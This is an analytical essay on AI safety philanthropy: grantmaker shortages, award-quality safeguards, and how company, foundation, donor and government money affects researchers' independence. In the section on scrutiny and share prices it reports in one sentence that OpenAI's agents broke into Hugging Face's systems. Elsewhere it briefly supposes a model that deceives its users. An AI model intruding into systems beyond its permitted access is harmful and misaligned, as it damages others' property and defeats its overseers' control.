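The number of experienced researchers grows slowly because they have to train their successors. If 100 of them each supervise three newcomers, and one newcomer in five becomes able to supervise others, the field will have 160 supervisors after two years. That is growth of about 26 per cent a year, whereas AI safety philanthropy may more than triple in 2026 alone. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, found a good supply of young technical researchers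 but too few senior ones to mentor them, which is consistent with this slow growth.

Grant staff are scarce too. Coefficient Giving is limited mainly by its own staff time, and it also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. In the discussion of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked why funders don't hire some of the many bright young people who want such jobs. Julian Hazell, who had written an earlier version of the post, had told Alexander that grantmakers need to be fairly senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Funders would therefore be hiring from the same small group that research organisations want as managers.

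Money is still the tighter limit in some places. The Survival and Flourishing Fund adviser struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 saw more good applicants than the fund could support. The UK institute also had to raise more money for proposals it already liked. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that talented people in China would like to work on safety full time, but independent groups there have almost no money, partly because of charity rules.

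The evidence suggests that the largest American philanthropy is short of people, while many smaller funders and groups are short of money. This evidence comes largely from funders and organisations describing their own problems, and those with money to give may notice a shortage of people more readily than a shortage of money. A large funder could respond by paying for training and management, and by funding smaller funders that already have good applicants waiting.

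### Ways to keep standards up

One remedy is to have separate panels make their own choices. Suppose two panels with the accuracy described above judge all 3,200 proposals independently. If the funder backs anything that either panel accepts, it will fund 126 good projects, but only 30 per cent of its awards will be good. If both panels have to agree, 88 per cent of awards will be good, but only 54 good projects will get money. As a compromise, the funder could give most of the budget to proposals that both panels like and let each panel spend a small amount on its own favourites. Some unusual ideas could then get funded even if everyone on one panel shared a belief that led them to reject those ideas. However, using two panels doubles the work of reviewing, and it helps much less if both make the same mistakes.

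A partial lottery takes less work. Reviewers remove weak proposals, and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest, as Pier's team suggested for the NIH. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* supports dividing the task this way. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 per cent of the time on whether a poorer application deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 per cent for top-scoring ones.

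The initial screening is essential, because fewer than 5 per cent of winners would be good if the funder drew from all 3,200 proposals. A lottery after screening wouldn't raise the share of good awards, but it would spare reviewers from making distinctions they can't make reliably and stop them from favouring familiar names. It would also let the funder measure additionality, since the winners and losers of a draw differ only by luck. If most of the losers carry out their projects anyway, the grants are adding little. A funder with strong reasons to back an exceptional team should fund it outside the lottery.

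Staged growth means raising the budget over several rounds and checking the quality of awards before each increase, as a stage gate does for one project. This gives supervisors time to train people, and would let the funder see a fall from 63 to 37 per cent before spending the whole budget. But it also delays funding, and Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more to organisations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

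Waiting is also financially risky, because much of the expected money depends on the value of AI companies. In September TNW linked the next wave of giving to two companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person Chen consulted guessed that the chance of this was about 10 per cent or higher. A donor who plans three rounds of grants could sell enough shares at the start to pay for all three.

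Staged growth works only if someone audits the earlier awards. Two or three years after a round, researchers with no stake in it could examine a random sample of projects. They could rerun the main experiments, try the methods on newer models, and look for capability work that applicants had relabelled as alignment research. A sample of 50 would usually estimate the share of good awards to within about 13 percentage points, enough to distinguish 37 per cent from 63 per cent. Auditors would still have to test substitutes for the systems that matter most, but they would have stronger models than the original reviewers did.

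Auditors should ask whether a project's question was worth the money and whether the team reported its results honestly. If they punished every failure, researchers would choose projects that were unlikely to fail, the opposite of what the Hughes programme achieved. The main consequences should fall on the people who chose the projects. A panel whose earlier awards hold up well could get a larger share of the next budget, and one that kept funding relabelled work could lose its place.

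## Whether funded researchers stay independent

Auditors can correct a panel's mistakes only if they are free to report them. A researcher who finds that a company's model deceives its users needs the same freedom. How much freedom a grant leaves the researcher depends partly on whether the funder can choose the research question, block publication, or end support after an unwelcome finding.

Suppose a company pays a university group $500,000 to test its newest model for dishonesty. The company could limit the study to simple factual questions, which the model nearly always answers truthfully. It could demand a contract that lets it approve the paper, or pay month by month and stop after the first bad result. Even a funder that does none of this can influence the work, because a group that will need another grant next year knows which results would help it get one.

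Every funder limits what researchers can study to some extent, as the Alignment Project did by restricting its call to alignment. This is harmless unless the funder can steer researchers away from subjects that might embarrass it or cost it money.

### Company money

OpenAI's $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project does well on all three questions. OpenAI said it would not influence which projects the UK AI Security Institute chose, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that also backs the project, helps administer the grant. OpenAI therefore could not reject a study because it might make the company's training methods look bad. It also claims no right to approve papers, and the teams' contracts are with the institute.

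OpenAI can decline to pay for another round, but it would have trouble punishing a particular team, because the institute would decide which grants to drop. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists 13 other backers, and OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund. Losing that money would mean about 12 fewer grants of average size.

Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, leads the OpenAI board committee that makes the final decision on releasing new models. There is no sign that this connection affected any grant, but the project should say publicly how it handles such ties.

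Funded researchers also depend on companies for models and computing. A team with unconditional funding can still need a company's permission to study that company's best model. If the company withdraws the model partway through an experiment that relies on it, the experiment will end even if the funding continues.

Companies often pay in credits for their own products, which increases this dependence. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service. The grants fund research on models whose weights are public, so a team that fell out with the company could continue its work elsewhere, though at its own expense.

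OpenAI kept more control over a programme on economic opportunity and social resilience, which includes some work on AI safety. It chose 14 projects itself from more than 400 proposals and offered them a total of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). The credits, which make up as much as half the support, can't be used to study a rival's models.

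An independent fund manager protects researchers from funders' influence only while it operates. In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined several philanthropies in setting up the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute managed the fund at first, but announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, announced the next grantees in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

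### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with holdings worth about $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times' account of a tax filing, divides the $167 billion into $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares.

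Some of the same people help to run both OpenAI and its foundation. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the foundation's work on "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) explains that the foundation would also gain more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. More than 60 organisations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed out of concern about whether OpenAI's charitable assets would serve the public. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the foundation's governance alarms nonprofit leaders and watchdogs most.

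In mid-2026 the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, according to Zaremba in *Resilience in the age of AI*. A research finding that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 per cent would cost the foundation about $1.7 billion, or about 13 times the value of those grants. The foundation wouldn't necessarily suppress such a finding, since its mission is to benefit humanity and it is free to put safety above the share price, but its staff would have to act against a very large financial interest.

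The $130 million is for work on model safety, biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba doesn't say how it will be divided, but an equal split would give model safety about $33 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's whole fund.

The OpenAI Foundation has since announced large grants in other areas, including more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). By December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Yet on 5 November its news page still had no announcement naming the recipients of the AI resilience grants. Outsiders can't judge how independent those recipients are until the foundation publishes their names and the terms of their grants.

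The OpenAI Foundation has given money with few conditions elsewhere. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 local nonprofits, which can use any company's AI tools or none. Similar terms for model safety would let a group use the foundation's money to study OpenAI's faults and to buy access to competitors' models for comparison.

In September, the foundation also appointed a critic, Alignment Research Center founder Paul Christiano, to its board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That requires people outside the companies to do the verifying, with incomes that don't depend on what they find.

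### The projected wave of AI philanthropy

Much more money could come from people who own shares in AI companies. In a September interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put new giving at about $40 billion a year. He was describing Nan Ransohoff's $370 billion projection, which assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public.

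Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Anthropic's owners can't sell all their shares as soon as the company lists. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, and the co-founders and largest holders up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first day. Some gifts could therefore arrive soon, but the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell shares to fund theirs.

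Berger also assumes that donors will give away 10 per cent of their assets a year, which may be too high. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* expects AI donors to give like earlier rich donors, at rates nearer the legal minimum, which for American private foundations is generally about 5 per cent of assets a year. Giving at that rate would reduce Berger's projection to $18.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation isn't a private foundation, and the $1 billion it has approved is about 0.6 per cent of its assets at the end of 2025. It has had those assets for little more than a year, so its giving may still rise a lot.

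Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes report that roughly $300 billion of new wealth could go to philanthropy over the next several years. Like Ransohoff's projection, this estimate covers every cause.

### Whether scrutiny depends on share prices

TNW argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its funding will rise and fall with the companies' worth. It gives the example of Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Berger says Redwood's work would not exist without philanthropy.

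Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from a Facebook fortune, so its grant to Redwood doesn't by itself show that AI wealth funds scrutiny of AI. But its funding sources are changing. It directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, according to Stanford PACS, and Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Berger insists that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

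TNW argues that donors who own AI shares may become less able or less willing to fund outside research. If the shares crash, donors will have less to give, perhaps just after an accident that made the research more urgent. While the shares are valuable, their owners lose money if a researcher shows that a product is dangerous.

The OpenAI Foundation illustrates why donors' willingness to fund research is a harder problem than their ability to do so. If its holdings fell by 80 per cent, it would still have about $33 billion, enough to repeat its $130 million in AI resilience grants more than 250 times. Smaller donors with most of their wealth in one company are much more exposed, and valuations can change quickly. OpenAI's rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in November, though the company had first sought $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion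 in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

Donors can partly break the link by diversifying. If the foundation sold $5 billion of its holdings, or 3 per cent, and bought government bonds, it could pay $130 million a year for 38 years even if the bonds earned nothing. That would protect the grants from a crash, but it would do little to change what the foundation is willing to fund, because it would still own the other 97 per cent.

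An irrevocable gift does more to protect researchers' independence, provided the donor gives up control as well as ownership. Suppose an Anthropic employee gives $10 million in shares to a separate charity whose trustees have no ties to the company. The employee can't take the money back after a critical report, and the trustees can sell the shares. If they keep them, the charity's budget will still depend on Anthropic's share price. And if the employee can tell the trustees which grants to make, researchers still have reason to keep the employee happy.

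A promised grant protects researchers much less than a completed gift. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) recalls the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had championed effective altruism. When his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, failed in 2022, its charitable fund could not pay many of the grants it had promised. Having many donors with Anthropic shares helps if one of them loses interest, but a fall in the share price could reduce what all of them can give.

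### Government money

Government funding depends far less on AI valuations, and a government doesn't usually lose money when a company's model fails a test. But it can have political or military reasons to prefer some research questions and results.

The main weakness of AI Forge is that companies, defence agencies and other government bodies set its challenges. An academic who thinks armed forces should not use a certain kind of system at all will find it hard to fit that question into the programme. Publication is less of a problem, since the projects should normally appear under open licences. Staff at a government laboratory have less protection. The American testing centre, for example, has stopped publishing its research.

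Governments can also end support for reasons unrelated to the findings. A minister redirected the UK institute towards security with a letter, and a new administration can go much further. Berger says that some of the work of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, was amazing and that the government "catastrophically cut" it. An alignment group funded by only one government faces the same kind of risk, even if its research is good.

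Limits on foreign staff, such as AI Forge's, make some researchers more vulnerable to pressure from sponsors. Someone whose visa depends on their job may be slower to publish a result that annoys the sponsor. Such limits may be reasonable for classified work, but they are hard to justify for theory that will be made public.

### Comparing safeguards

The following table compares five common safeguards.

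| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with its own reviewers | One donor choosing the projects or punishing a single grantee | Donors may all leave, or the fund's manager may close |
| Endowment | A funder ending support after a bad result | Trustees may have their own ties, and most of the money sits unspent |
| Several funders for each grantee | One funder closing the group by leaving | Funders whose wealth has the same source may leave together |
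| Fixed term with guaranteed payments | A funder stopping halfway through | Researchers may avoid criticism as renewal approaches |
| Published conflicts of interest | Hidden ties between funders, reviewers and grantees | The ties still exist |

None of these guarantees publication, so the grant agreement has to give researchers the final decision on publishing ordinary results and send dangerous details to an independent panel.

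Having several funders can greatly reduce a research group's risk of closure. Suppose each funder has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in a given year. A group with one funder then has a 10 per cent chance of closing. If it has five equal funders who decide independently, and can survive the loss of two, that chance falls to about 0.9 per cent. If all five own shares in the same AI company and leave together when the price falls, the risk is back to 10 per cent. Having more funders also means more applications and reports, which take up researchers' time.

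An endowment offers stronger protection but is very expensive. If it spends 4 per cent a year, a group that needs $10 million annually would need an endowment of $250 million, more than the $160 million Resolution grant. A funder who expects superintelligence within a few years would leave most of that money unspent during the years that matter. The funder could instead give five years of funding to a separate trustee, who would hold it in safe investments and pay it out on a fixed schedule.

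Long-established foundations can offer funding for a fixed term without depending on wealth from AI. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), for example, has announced a five-year, $100 million programme on security risks from AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Grantees can see how long the money should last, although this isn't an alignment programme.

Publishing conflicts of interest works best when the people concerned also recuse themselves. Christiano still advises the US government and has agreed to keep out of matters involving OpenAI and model evaluations, according to Cadena 3. This protects the government's judgement, but the government loses Christiano's advice on the subjects where it would be most useful, a tradeoff that will often arise in a small field.

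Mathematics has a recent example of a pooled fund. After mathematicians criticised how OpenAI had released its AI-generated results, the company gave $5 million to help them examine and understand such work. The Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science, manages and awards the money, according to the company's statement in Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat*. Contributions from Anthropic and Simons have raised the total to $15 million in money and other resources, and Simons will distribute some of it through an open call, according to Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026). Neither company chooses who receives the grants, though both supply the models and computing.

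The Health Effects Institute, an American nonprofit founded in 1980 that studies air pollution, took money from both carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates them. Industry groups had disputed findings that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, but in 2000 the institute published a reanalysis that supported those findings. Because carmakers had helped fund the institute, they could hardly dismiss the result as the regulator's propaganda.

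An alignment fund could copy this mix of industry and public money, but it would also have to secure access to models, which companies can withhold. Pollution researchers, by contrast, can measure the air without a carmaker's permission. A company that joined the fund could promise in writing to keep a named model available to grantees for the length of their projects, whatever they found.
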